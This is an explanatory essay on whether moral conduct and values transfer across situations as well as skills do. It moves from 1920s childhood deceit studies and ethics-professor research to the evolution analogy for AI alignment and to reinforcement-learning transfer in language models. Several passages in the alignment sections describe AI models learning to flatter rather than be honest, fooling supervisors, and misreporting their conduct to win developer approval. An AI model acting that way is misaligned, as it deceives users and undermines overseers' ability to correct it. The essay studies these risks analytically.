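A student gives up nothing by using statistics to explain a baseball player's second season, but acting on a moral rule often requires a sacrifice, so conduct might transfer differently from skill. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, two researchers at Teachers College, Columbia University, studied conduct directly by giving thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal.

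Many schools at the time taught honesty as a general trait and expected a child who learned it in class to practise it everywhere. May doubted this because, as he told a conference in 1928, habits "transfer only to situations that have elements in common". Thorndike, whose division at Columbia ran the project, had already made the same argument about skills.

### Chances to cheat

Hartshorne and May published their studies of deceit in 1928. According to Fairchild's (2006) dissertation on the project, they had tested 10,865 pupils for about four hours each in public schools, private schools and an orphanage.

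In one classroom test, pupils answered vocabulary questions and handed in their papers. The researchers secretly copied the answers, returned the papers in a later lesson with an answer key, and asked the pupils to mark their own work. The researchers could then count every answer a pupil had changed. In another test, children tried to complete a puzzle with their eyes shut. The chance of completing one wooden puzzle three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096, so a child who succeeded all three times had almost certainly peeped.

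To test stealing, an examiner gave each child a box of puzzles that also held a dime, which seemed to belong to a puzzle nobody was using. The children put the boxes back themselves, not knowing that the examiner could trace each box to a seat. Other tests let children exaggerate their results in athletic contests, cheat at party games or get forbidden help with homework. To test lying, the researchers asked the children afterwards whether they had cheated.

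A child who cheated on one test was only somewhat more likely than other children to cheat on a different one. The correlation between different kinds of test averaged about 0.2, where 0 means no connection and 1 means perfect agreement. It was much higher when both tests offered the same temptation, such as an answer key. TIME's *Cheater Children* reported that in May's tests of 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, 3 percent cheated under close watch and more cheated once the teacher left the room.

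Brighter children cheated less, but they may not have been more honest. A child who already knows most of the answers has fewer wrong answers to change, so a cheating test that uses an answer key partly measures vocabulary.

Moral instruction seemed to make little difference. Children who belonged to organizations that claimed to teach honesty deceived about as much as children who didn't. Children enrolled in Sunday schools deceived less, but this could be a selection effect, since honesty also correlated with a family's social and economic position. Hartshorne and May concluded that the usual ways of teaching ideals "probably do little good and may do some harm". They acknowledged that they had run no conclusive experiments on teaching, so their data can't show what a better programme would have achieved. They recommended giving children regular practice at honest conduct in particular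 situations.

Hartshorne and May measured moral knowledge separately, using tests they describe in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*. A child's score had no clear relation to the child's behavior. But the shared standards of whole classes were related to their conduct, which suggests that children were following the group more than their own knowledge. They wrote that "many a boy has three vocabularies" and keeps the one for Sunday school apart from the ones for the dinner table and the alley.

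### Specific habits or a general trait

Hartshorne and May took the low correlations to mean that honesty is not a single trait. They thought a child's behaviour depends mainly on the situation and on what the child has learned in similar ones. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel extended the argument to personality in general. He argued that researchers had been wrong since 1928 to assume that the most conscientious person in one situation would be among the most conscientious in others, and that they should look for consistency elsewhere. Scores on a trait questionnaire seldom correlated above 0.3 with behaviour in a particular situation. His view became known as situationism.

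The philosopher John Doris, in *Character and Consistency*, applied it to ethics. In the tradition going back to Aristotle, a brave person stands firm in the most terrifying situations, not just in mildly frightening ones. Doris distinguishes consistency, showing a trait across very different situations, from stability, showing it repeatedly in similar ones. These resemble far and near transfer, respectively. Hartshorne and May found a good deal of stability but little consistency.

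Other psychologists saw a modest general trait in the same data. In *General and Specific Factors in Character*, J. B. Maller applied the method that Charles Spearman had used to argue for a general factor of ability. He found a common factor in the character tests and interpreted it as a readiness to give up a small gain now for a larger one later. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed the tests of deceit, keeping only those with reliable scores, and found that a single dimension accounted for 35 to 43 percent of the variation.

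Seymour Epstein explained in 1979 how people could have a general trait even though their individual acts were only weakly correlated. Any one act depends on accidents, such as whether a child slept badly or noticed the dime. These accidents tend to cancel out over many acts. Epstein had students record their feelings and behaviour every day. One day's record seldom correlated with another's at more than 0.3, but averages over about two weeks often correlated at 0.8 or higher.

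The Spearman-Brown formula shows how quickly this happens. If single tests correlate at r, then for a total of n tests

reliability = nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

With nine tests and a correlation of 0.2 between tests, the reliability is 1.8 ÷ 2.6, or 0.69. Children's totals on those nine tests should therefore correlate at about 0.69 with their totals on nine others of the same kind. The reliability would be 0.50 with four tests and 0.83 with twenty.

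Mischel replied that Epstein had mostly averaged the same behaviour over many days, which shows that behaviour is stable over time but not that it is consistent across situations. He and Philip Peake recorded many kinds of conscientious behaviour among college students, such as keeping a tidy room and coming to class on time. Even after they averaged repeated observations of each kind, the mean correlation between different kinds was only 0.13.

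That objection doesn't apply to the calculation for nine tests of honesty, because the tests put children in different situations. But a child's next act is still hard to predict. On the same assumptions, a child's total on nine tests would correlate at only about 0.37 with the result of a tenth. A school can learn a lot from nine tests about which pupils are more honest over a year, but Mischel's pessimism is closer to the truth when predicting whether a particular pupil will take a particular dime.

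Low correlations can also hide a kind of consistency. Suppose that 10 percent of children cheat on a risky test and 50 percent on a safe one, and that everyone who cheats on the risky test also cheats on the safe one. Each child could then have a fixed limit to the temptation he or she will resist, but the correlation between the tests would be only 0.33. Hartshorne and May scored many of their tests by the amount of cheating, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

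### Cheating when nobody can check

More recent experiments have found strong stability in dishonest behavior. According to the University of Marburg's *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations* (2024), Isabel Thielmann and three colleagues measured the dishonesty of 1,916 people three times over up to three years. In each task, a person could gain by lying about something the experimenters couldn't see, such as the result of a coin toss. The reward was sometimes money and sometimes escape from tedious work.

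The experimenters can't tell from one report whether a person lied, but they know how many people should win by chance. The share of people who claim to have won both tasks then shows whether the same people keep lying. In a hypothetical case, 40 percent of people lie in each of two tasks, and honest people win each task a quarter of the time. About 30 percent of people would claim to have won both if lying in one task were unrelated to lying in the other, compared with about 44 percent if the same people lied both times.

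Thielmann and her colleagues found strong consistency in most cases. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), she says earlier researchers found less because they compared very different situations, whereas her tasks all had the same structure. She also warns against generalizing too freely from one situation to another. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, her tasks were far apart in time but close in most other ways, so her result is compatible with the 1928 result. In *Once Dishonest, Always Dishonest?* (2020), Liu studied cheating, faking and other kinds of dishonesty among 733 applicants to graduate programmes, and concluded that dishonesty at one stage of selection doesn't necessarily carry over to the next.

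Outside the laboratory, people partly choose which temptations they face. In *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* (Houdek, Bahník and colleagues, 2021), participants chose between two similar tasks, only one of which allowed cheating. Those who chose that one reported more correct answers than people randomly assigned to it. Experiments that put everyone in the same situation miss this effect, so they may understate how much people's conduct differs in ordinary life.

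People can also look inconsistent because an experimenter is measuring the wrong value. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* reports that some people who score high on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that includes fairness and a lack of greed, lied to make payments more equal. The pattern only partly held up in a second group. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, people cheated more when a charity gained at no cost to them. Someone who lies to share money may care steadily about fairness and much less about reporting dice rolls accurately.

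### A general factor of antisocial traits

According to Doris, the traditional idea of character also assumes that someone with one good trait will probably have others. Bad traits do tend to go together. In 2018 Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler examined nine of them, including narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and found that a single dimension accounted for much of what they had in common. They named it the Dark Factor and defined it as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

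Thielmann and her colleagues found that this factor was related to lying and to how consistently people lied. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, a review of research on students, reports links between Machiavellianism and dishonesty that range from weak (0.18 for the effort students put into lying) to very strong (0.65 to 0.69 for cheating in one study). Questionnaires can inflate such figures, because students who admit to manipulating people may also be more willing to admit to cheating.

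Like the general factor of ability, the Dark Factor describes differences between people, so it doesn't show that teaching someone not to cheat would make them less cruel.

### Ethics professors

If studying ethics improved conduct, ethics professors should behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight topics, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, giving to charity, donating blood and eating meat.

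The ethicists held stricter views on some of these, but they did not behave significantly better than both of the other groups on any of them. The difference between views and conduct was clearest for meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 percent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 percent of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that could be due to chance.

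Schwitzgebel and Rust checked some of the professors' claims directly by sending them e-mails that appeared to come from students. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports that ethicists answered 62 percent of them and non-philosophers 58 percent. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98 percent of students' e-mails answered about 64 percent of these, so self-reports were clearly a poor substitute for observing behavior.

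Schwitzgebel and Rust add in their overview, *The Behavior of Ethicists*, that ethicists were no more likely than others to act on the views they expressed. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a later study in which Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They found much the same, except that the ethicists reported eating less meat as well as disapproving of it more.

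These results don't prove that studying ethics has no effect. The professors chose their own fields, and people who find morality difficult may be more drawn to ethics. An effect could also be too small to detect in groups of about 200. But the results support Soares's decision not to count correct answers to moral questions as evidence of good values. Ethicists have far more practice than other professors at reasoning about right and wrong, and that practice had little visible effect on their behavior.

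### A class about meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of charitable donations by students. Together they suggested that ethics teaching had no effect, but he thought they were too few to support a conclusion.

He then helped run a better test. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article about the ethics of eating meat, could watch an 11-minute video and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The other, an active control group, did the same for charitable giving. The researchers then examined anonymized records of what students bought with their campus meal cards. Scientific American notes that the students didn't know their purchases would be examined,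 so they had no reason to change them for the researchers' benefit.

The share of the meat group's purchases that contained meat fell from 52 percent before the class to 45 percent afterwards, while the control group's share stayed at 52 percent. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound during about two months of records. In the meat group, 43 percent agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 percent in the control group. The effect on purchases, 7 percentage points, was therefore about half the 14-point effect on opinions.

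Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because students' attitudes to it are unstable and their behaviour is easy to measure. An effect on a loosely held habit doesn't imply an effect on one that students would find painful to give up. The transfer from classroom to cafeteria was far in place and purpose, but the lesson and the purchases both concerned meat, and nobody tested whether the students also became kinder or more honest.

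A follow-up by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, covered 730 students in three classes, who also ate less meat afterwards. All of them read an article in favour of vegetarianism, so the experiment had no comparison group that had studied something else. Andrew Jalil and colleagues included such a group when they tested a talk on how meat affects the climate and health. Students who heard the talk bought less meat, and a later report found that the reduction lasted three years. Some of those students may have been protecting their own health, which would not be a change in moral conduct.

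### Character education in schools

Schools can also train conduct for years instead of an hour. In 2011 Joseph Durlak and colleagues pooled studies of 213 school programmes in social and emotional learning, which teach children to manage their feelings, get along with others and make responsible decisions. The programmes improved the skills they taught by 0.57 standard deviations and reduced bad behaviour by 0.22. The effect on behaviour was therefore about 0.4 times the effect on skills, but only about half of the studies assigned pupils or schools at random.

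A large trial, reported in 2010 by the research arm of the US Department of Education, had less encouraging results. It tested seven programmes meant to improve children's social development and character. Researchers randomly assigned 84 elementary schools to use one of the programmes or carry on as usual, and followed more than 6,000 pupils from third to fifth grade. On average, the programmes made no reliable difference to 20 measures of behaviour, social skills, schoolwork and the atmosphere at school.

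The other schools were also teaching character in their own ways, so the trial shows that adopting a designed programme added little to what schools already did, not that teaching character is useless. The measures relied largely on reports by pupils, parents and teachers, who might have missed a small change in how children behaved when nobody was watching.

### Comparing conduct with skills

The ratios for conduct don't measure the same thing as those for skills, though they look respectable beside them. The ratios for conduct are about 0.5 for the class on meat and 0.4 for Durlak's programmes, while those for skills are about 0.05 or lower for memory training and about 1 for the statistics lessons. In the class on meat, the "trained" gain was a change of opinion, and participants in the programmes that Durlak studied often practised the very behaviour that researchers later recorded. These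 were short distances compared with the one from a memory game to a reasoning test. No study described here randomly assigned children to honesty training in one setting and then observed their behaviour in a very different one.

Noise makes effects on conduct look smaller than they are. A good reasoning test has dozens of questions, while many studies of morality record one choice. The measured effect, in standard deviations, is on average the true effect times the square root of the measure's reliability. Suppose a programme raised children's general honesty by 0.5 standard deviations. If tests of honesty correlate with each other at 0.2, one test has a reliability of 0.2, and the expected gain on it would be 0.5 × √0.2, or 0.22. The combined score from nine tests has a reliability of 0.69, so the expected gain would be 0.5 × √0.69, or 0.42. Recording a single moral choice could therefore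 produce a small measured effect even if the programme worked fairly well.

Motives cause a different problem, which extra tests can't remove. Offering the Indian market children money for correct answers didn't raise their scores, because they were already doing what they could. But offering someone money to lie changes the choice they face. A person who is honest when a dime is at stake and dishonest when the prize is a job may have carried the same value into both settings, but not held it strongly enough to resist the larger prize. To compare honesty fairly with skills, researchers would have to change the setting while keeping the temptation equally strong, which Hartshorne and May did not do in their tests with answer keys, dimes and party games.

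## Human evolution: abilities that spread and an aim that did not

Psychologists have rarely, if ever, trained a skill and a value together and then tested whether both carried over to an unfamiliar setting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think human evolution was in effect a single experiment of this kind on the whole species.

Natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave more copies of them. Inclusive genetic fitness measures a person's success at this. It counts the person's own children and the extra children that relatives have because of the person's help, with less weight for more distant relatives. Selection for fitness eventually produced brains that can do rocket science, which was no use to our ancestors, but it did not produce people who want inclusive genetic fitness. Many people use contraception, and nobody bids their life savings to be a sperm donor, as Steven Byrnes,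 an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, points out.

### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares later ran, gave a short version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) to be deadly. He argues that people can discover a false belief when their predictions fail, but they can't discover a strange aim this way because an aim implies no predictions. He concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment "once capabilities start to generalize far".

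Soares compares good thinking to a well that many different kinds of training slide into. But he calls the aim of that thinking a "free parameter", because good thinking can serve almost any aim.

The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Selection for fitness shaped both the abilities and the motives of early humans.
2. In their environment, those motives led people to do things that raised their fitness, such as eating, having sex and looking after children.
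3. The abilities went on working in environments very unlike that one.
4. In the new environments, the motives often led people away from fitness, and people who learned what fitness was did not adopt it as their aim.
5. The reason is that almost any aim requires accurate beliefs and good plans, so the world corrects faulty ones, but it does not correct aims.
6. The same is true of AI systems that developers train by rewarding good results.
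7. So if an AI system's abilities come to work far outside its training, it will by default stop pursuing what its developers wanted.

In Soares's favourite example, food, people who understand evolution could in principle give up enjoying meals and eat only as much as reproduction requires. He observes that clever people often want more accurate beliefs but don't want to replace their tastes with calculations of fitness. He accepts that AI developers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the problem and change how they train their systems.

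The example leaves it unclear whether an aim failed to transfer or was never there. Nobody 100,000 years ago had the concept of genetic fitness, so nobody could have wanted it. The studies of LOGO lessons had a similar problem, because children who had not learned to program had nothing to transfer. If values are defined by behaviour, early humans did roughly value reproduction, and modern humans value it less. But the example is better evidence that training can produce the right behaviour without the intended motive than that a learned motive fails in new situations.

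### How a species that transfers badly reached the Moon

The claim that human abilities generalize far is puzzling given the experiments on human learning. Chess masters remember random boards little better than beginners do, and children who can work out the price of onions in their heads often can't do subtraction on paper. Yet humans flew to the Moon, and, as Soares notes, they did so without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

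Separating the two kinds of training resolves most of the puzzle. Psychologists train people for a few weeks and then test them on something else. In the argument from evolution, the training is natural selection, and the test comes after each person has spent decades learning. Selection gave people an ability to learn, which is different from a skill that transfers. A rocket engineer studies rockets for years rather than adapting her ancestors' hunting skills, and her own skills may end up as narrow as a chess master's.

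She also doesn't need to be good at everything. Some of the people who worked on the Moon landings designed engines and others designed spacesuits, and most did work close to what they had trained for. A large enough group of specialists can cover a wide range of tasks without any far transfer.

Those specialists also built on what earlier generations had worked out. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they made stone tools. An engineer in the 1960s could learn in one course the mechanics that had taken centuries to develop.

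The Moon landing is therefore compatible with transfer ratios near zero. It still supports part of Soares's view, because human abilities reached far beyond the conditions that shaped them. But people extended those abilities through a long series of new lessons, and their aims could also change with each one. An AI system might need fewer steps, since a single language model learns from the writings of all the specialists at once.

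### Pope's case against the comparison

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that human abilities grew so suddenly because people accumulate knowledge across generations. In most species, animals pass on their genes but almost nothing they learn. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the species' genes once. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. These numbers are guesses, and the comparison assumes that an adjustment in one brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off.

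AI developers don't have this bottleneck. They put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result, rather than splitting it among millions of tiny models. Pope says that to recreate the human leap, a developer would have to build a second learning process inside the first, give it about a billion times as much learning, leave human values out of its objective, and let it run unsupervised. He considers this obviously dangerous.

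Pope also objects to the claim about values on separate grounds. Soares treats early humans as a trained system and modern humans as the same system in a new environment. But each person learns from scratch, and someone who grows up with ice cream and contraception learns in the modern environment from the start. Early and modern humans are more like two models with the same design and different training data. A closer test of Soares's claim would follow an adult who moved from a band of foragers to a city and compare whether her skills or her values carried over better.

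Pope thinks AI could still advance very quickly, either by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data. He expects today's methods of training values to keep working through most such advances with some ordinary engineering, much as they have through past changes in how developers build models. He considers self-gathered data riskier, because a system that repeatedly chose what to learn from might drift away from human values.

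The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thinks both of Pope's routes closely resemble culture, since people also work out how to teach each other and create material to teach with. The idea that each person is a new training run doesn't reassure him, because a system's aims would then depend heavily on the details of its data, which developers keep changing. He also argues that if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would count that as good news about AI, so the actual history must be at least somewhat bad news.

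Pope replied in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that powerful learning systems in general tend to make sudden leaps in ability. By Bayes' rule,

odds of G after seeing the human leap = odds before × P(leap if G) ÷ P(leap if not G).

Suppose someone starts with even odds on G and thinks the human leap was certain if G is true. If they give the leap only a 1 in 100 chance when G is false, the leap raises their odds on G to 100 to 1. But Pope holds that culture made the leap nearly certain whether or not G is true, in which case the odds stay about even. Someone who gave culture alone a 50 percent chance of producing the leap would end up at 2 to 1.

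Pope argues persuasively that if a bottleneck that AI lacks caused the human leap, human history is weak evidence about how suddenly AI will improve. Mowshowitz is right that "no evidence" is too strong, since it requires near certainty about what caused one event in the distant past. The claim about aims depends less on speed. Evolution selected only for fitness but produced intelligent beings who don't want fitness, and that would be true even if culture had taken ten times as long to develop. This shows that such an outcome is possible, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often to expect it.

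### Whether fitness was a target

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, rejects the argument's premise. He holds that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait and was never something selection aimed to instil. *Concepts of fitness and selection*, a paper on evolutionary theory, similarly argues that under all four major definitions it discusses, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

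Suppose that 1 percent of a population has an inherited liking for ripe fruit, and that people who have it leave 1.1 times as many surviving children as people who don't. If children take after their parents, the ratio of fruit-lovers to others grows 1.1-fold each generation. After 50 generations it has grown about 117-fold, and fruit-lovers are 54 percent of the population. The factor of 1.1 describes how fast the liking spreads, but people who inherit the liking don't inherit a wish to have more children along with it.

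On this view, the values evolution gave humans transferred very well. People still like sweet food, sex and company, and some of these likings now extend to things no early human encountered, such as ice cream. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace also argue that humans have done well even by the standard of fitness. Most people still want children, the species has not died out, and its descendants might one day settle other planets. However, most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep their populations steady.

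Whether human values transferred to the modern world depends on how one describes them. A liking for sugar transferred almost perfectly, but behaviour that maximizes fitness did not. The same dependence on description weakened Thorndike's theory of identical elements, because people could choose the elements after seeing whether transfer had occurred.

AI developers are in a different position because they can say in advance what they want. But Sotala's point about fitness may apply to them too. The reward in AI training also determines which behaviour grows stronger, and a system need not adopt as its goal either the reward or what its developers meant the reward to represent. If a developer rewards answers that users like, hoping for honesty, the system may learn to please people instead. Even if that habit transferred perfectly to every new situation, the developer would still not have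 the honesty they hoped for.

### Judging and doing

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes the opposite prediction in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). His main reason is that judging whether an outcome is good is much easier than bringing it about. For example, far more people criticize films than could direct one. He thinks most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and very few come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. He also says children learn to assess situations well before they learn to steer them. Byrnes gives the example of a person who doesn't know how to make a plague but firmly opposes making one. If people can pass their preferences on to an AI system, those preferences will cover many things that neither they nor the system can yet do.

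Millidge is probably right about judging, but his evidence concerns how hard judging is, and an easy skill doesn't necessarily transfer further than a hard one. Adding small numbers is easier than designing a bridge, but we can't infer from this how much either skill would help with a new task. He may also be too generous about human judgement, since people in many societies judged slavery acceptable for centuries.

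More importantly, recognizing a good outcome is a capability. The ethics professors in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey judged eating meat more harshly than other professors did, but ate it about as often. If AI systems resemble them, they could accurately judge what people value in every new situation but act on it less reliably. Millidge's argument does remove the worry that a system would have to work out human values from scratch each time its abilities grew, but developers would still have to make the system act on what it knows.

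### A designer who comes back after 100,000 years

In 2025 Byrnes reviewed both sides of this dispute and proposed a different comparison. He agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to be very informative. He asks readers to imagine Ev, a minor goddess who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them brains that learn throughout life and built-in drives such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tested the design in Africa, found that it worked, and left.

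When Ev returns in 2025, much of what she finds surprises her. Some people care a great deal about the position of Jupiter. Others take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. She made people enjoy views from high ground so that they would spot food and danger, but now they sit indoors and enjoy the views in video games. People still have the drives she gave them, as Sotala would point out, but they have used their intelligence to build a world where those drives lead to behaviour she never planned.

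An AI developer is more like Ev than like natural selection, because both Ev and the developer deliberately design a learning process and its rewards. Byrnes thinks the danger comes from systems that can keep producing ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them without help. For example, mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture covers how ideas are passed on but leaves out this ability to select and build on them. A system with this ability would keep creating situations its developers had never considered, and its values would have to hold up in each of them.

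Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not have this full set of abilities in early 2025. He noted that no AI system had yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture, which some have since done. But his argument depends on permanent learning, and a model can prove a theorem without permanently learning anything from it.

Byrnes considers several reasons for optimism and doubts each of them. People could stay involved at every step and clarify what they want as new options appear, but he expects developers to build systems that work without them. A system might keep its good motives however much it learned, but it might also find new ways to satisfy its own drives, as the video-game players did. Developers could also make the aim they want an explicit goal of the system, which Ev never managed. He thinks this might work, but only if the goal survived an unlimited series of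 new ideas. He leans towards pessimism, without much confidence.

The story of Ev addresses Pope's objection about design but not his objection that people are new training runs. Ev returned to find about 5,000 new generations, each raised in a slightly different world. Byrnes himself notes that within one lifetime people often avoid things that would strongly reward them, such as cocaine. Much of the change that surprised Ev therefore happened across generations rather than within a lifetime. The story is a better comparison for a line of AI systems that train their successors than for a single model whose training has finished.

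### Why the world might correct skills but not values

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, developed Yudkowsky's point about correction in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026). His first argument is that mistakes in training do less harm to capabilities than to values, which need much more precision. A developer who meant to train a model on weather data and accidentally used the Spanish Wikipedia would still get a more knowledgeable model. Even a model that learned to fool its supervisors would become cleverer by doing so. But if the people who rate a model's answers slightly prefer agreeable ones to sincere ones, training will favour agreeableness, and a truly sincere model will score worse.

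His second argument concerns what happens after training. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. Asked for the natural logarithm of 50, which is about 3.91, it might give 2.91. But raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power 2.91 gives roughly 18 instead of 50, and a bridge simulation that used the wrong figure would give absurd results. A capable model whose goal was a bridge that stands would trace the error and stop relying on the rule.

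Suppose that developers tried to make a model value niceness, but the training also rewarded flattery, and the model came to want people to depend on it emotionally. The model might notice this desire, but the desire wouldn't cause a calculation or a bridge to fail. Bushnaq thinks the model would decide what to do about the desire based on its other desires. It might give up the flattery, but it might equally give up the niceness or merge the two into something new.

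He sees the same difference in people. A rush of adrenaline helped early humans escape from tigers, but it harms students in a mathematics exam, so they learn to calm themselves down. When people use contraception, the desire for sex also no longer serves its original function, but few of them regard that as a fault to correct.

The contrast is sharpest for skills that people can check quickly, like calculation. When results take years to arrive or have many causes, as in military strategy, people may hold on to faulty methods for nearly as long as faulty values. Many of the students in Michigan's statistics course, for example, had presumably watched baseball for years without learning why a star rookie does worse in his second season.

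### Moral reflection and the wish for correction

People do sometimes change their values by thinking about them. Many who grew up accepting slavery came to oppose it, often after hearing what enslaved people had gone through. These accounts gave them new facts, which changed their minds because they already cared about suffering. A slave trader who didn't care could hear the same account and carry on. This fits Bushnaq's claim that people correct their values against other values they hold.

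It also suggests that he overstates how arbitrary the outcome for the flattering model would be. If niceness were by far the model's strongest value, learning that dependence harms people would give it a reason to stop encouraging dependence. Reflection could then repair a system with mostly good values, but it could also make a system with mostly bad values more consistently bad. In humans, however, reflection has shown no tendency to restore the aim that natural selection rewarded, since people who think hard about how to live seldom conclude that they should have as many descendants as possible.

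Society corrects people in another way, since those who lie or act cruelly lose friends and sometimes go to prison. But this mainly affects behavior that others can see. At the Manhattan school that May tested, more pupils cheated after the teacher left the room. Bushnaq expects the same of developers' supervision, and thinks any faults left in a system's values when supervision ends will tend to remain.

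A system that wanted its developers to correct it would be the most promising exception. For such a system, a faulty value would be a factual mistake about what the developers want. It could ask them whether they approve of making users dependent, and their answer would show that the flattery was a mistake, much as the failed calculation showed that the logarithm was wrong. Its other values could start out quite flawed, because it would use its own intelligence to help find the flaws.

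Bushnaq accepts this, but replies that developers must first instil the wish to be corrected, and make it strong enough to override the system's other desires. Soares would add that this wish conflicts with most other aims, since a system that lets people change its goals is less likely to achieve its current ones. These difficulties are serious, but the developers' task is still smaller than specifying every human value correctly, because they would need one value to be strong and accurate and could use it to improve the rest.

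A flaw in that one value would be hard to repair, because it would affect how the system looked for flaws. Suppose the system aimed for its developers' approval rather than their correction. It would still ask them questions, but it would learn to describe its conduct in ways that won praise, and it would have no reason to tell them it was doing this. Similarly, a town councillor who only wants to seem fair may ask a colleague to check her for conflicts of interest, as a fair councillor would, but only when she knows she has none.

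## How far trained skills spread in language models

Soares and Yudkowsky expect training on many different tasks to produce the same general habits of good thinking. Researchers can test this more cleanly on language models than on people, because they can copy a model, train each copy on a different subject and give every copy the same tests.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gets most of its skills in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts it to improve its predictions. A model that has learned some chemistry will predict a chemistry textbook better than one that hasn't.

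The second stage includes reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries the same problem several times, and each attempt scores 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one common method, each attempt then influences the training according to

weight = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts. It learns nothing from a problem if all the attempts succeed or all fail.

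Pre-training is unlike anything in the human studies because it covers so much that nobody can say with confidence which tests are far from it. A psychologist who trains people on the n-back, by contrast, knows that they have not also been practising the reasoning test. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, doubts that pre-training has any human counterpart. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the pre-training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. Reinforcement learning on a single subject is easier to compare with chess lessons or memory training, because it is narrow and follows much broader learning.

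### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pre-trained model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, and another learned by imitation, through fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model. The researchers then gave the copies 12 tests in three groups. The first group covered mathematics, the second covered science, programming, planning and medicine, and the third covered tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions about format.

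The transfer ratios in the table use percentage points in place of standard deviations.

| Tests | Before, % | After reinforcement learning, % | Ratio | After imitation, % | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | – | 49.8 | – |
| Other reasoning (4 tests) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 0.80 | 45.3 | 0.69 |
| Other reasoning without the planning test | 36.6 | 46.2 | 0.36 | 37.5 | 0.04 |
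| Little reasoning (4 tests) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 0.29 | 21.1 | −1.11 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0 for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Scores on the planning test rose from 10.7 percent to between 65 and 69 percent, however the researchers trained the model. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, gained less than five points in mathematics but the most in planning, so mathematical skill can't explain its planning gain. The original model may have been failing the test for some simple reason that any training in answering questions would fix, such as not answering in the expected form.

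Without the planning test, reinforcement learning still has a ratio of 0.36, well above the 0.05 or less for memory training in people. Imitation has a ratio close to zero, and it badly damaged the model's performance on tasks that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's choice of words much more than reinforcement learning. When they asked for a resignation e-mail, the model trained by imitation filled its answer with deliberations such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which it had picked up from the mathematics solutions. Reinforcement learning builds on the model's own answers, so it is less likely to disturb unrelated habits.

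They also tested more than 20 publicly available models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. Again, those trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by imitation. These models also differed in many other ways, so the experiment with a single starting model is better evidence.

### Conversation as a control group

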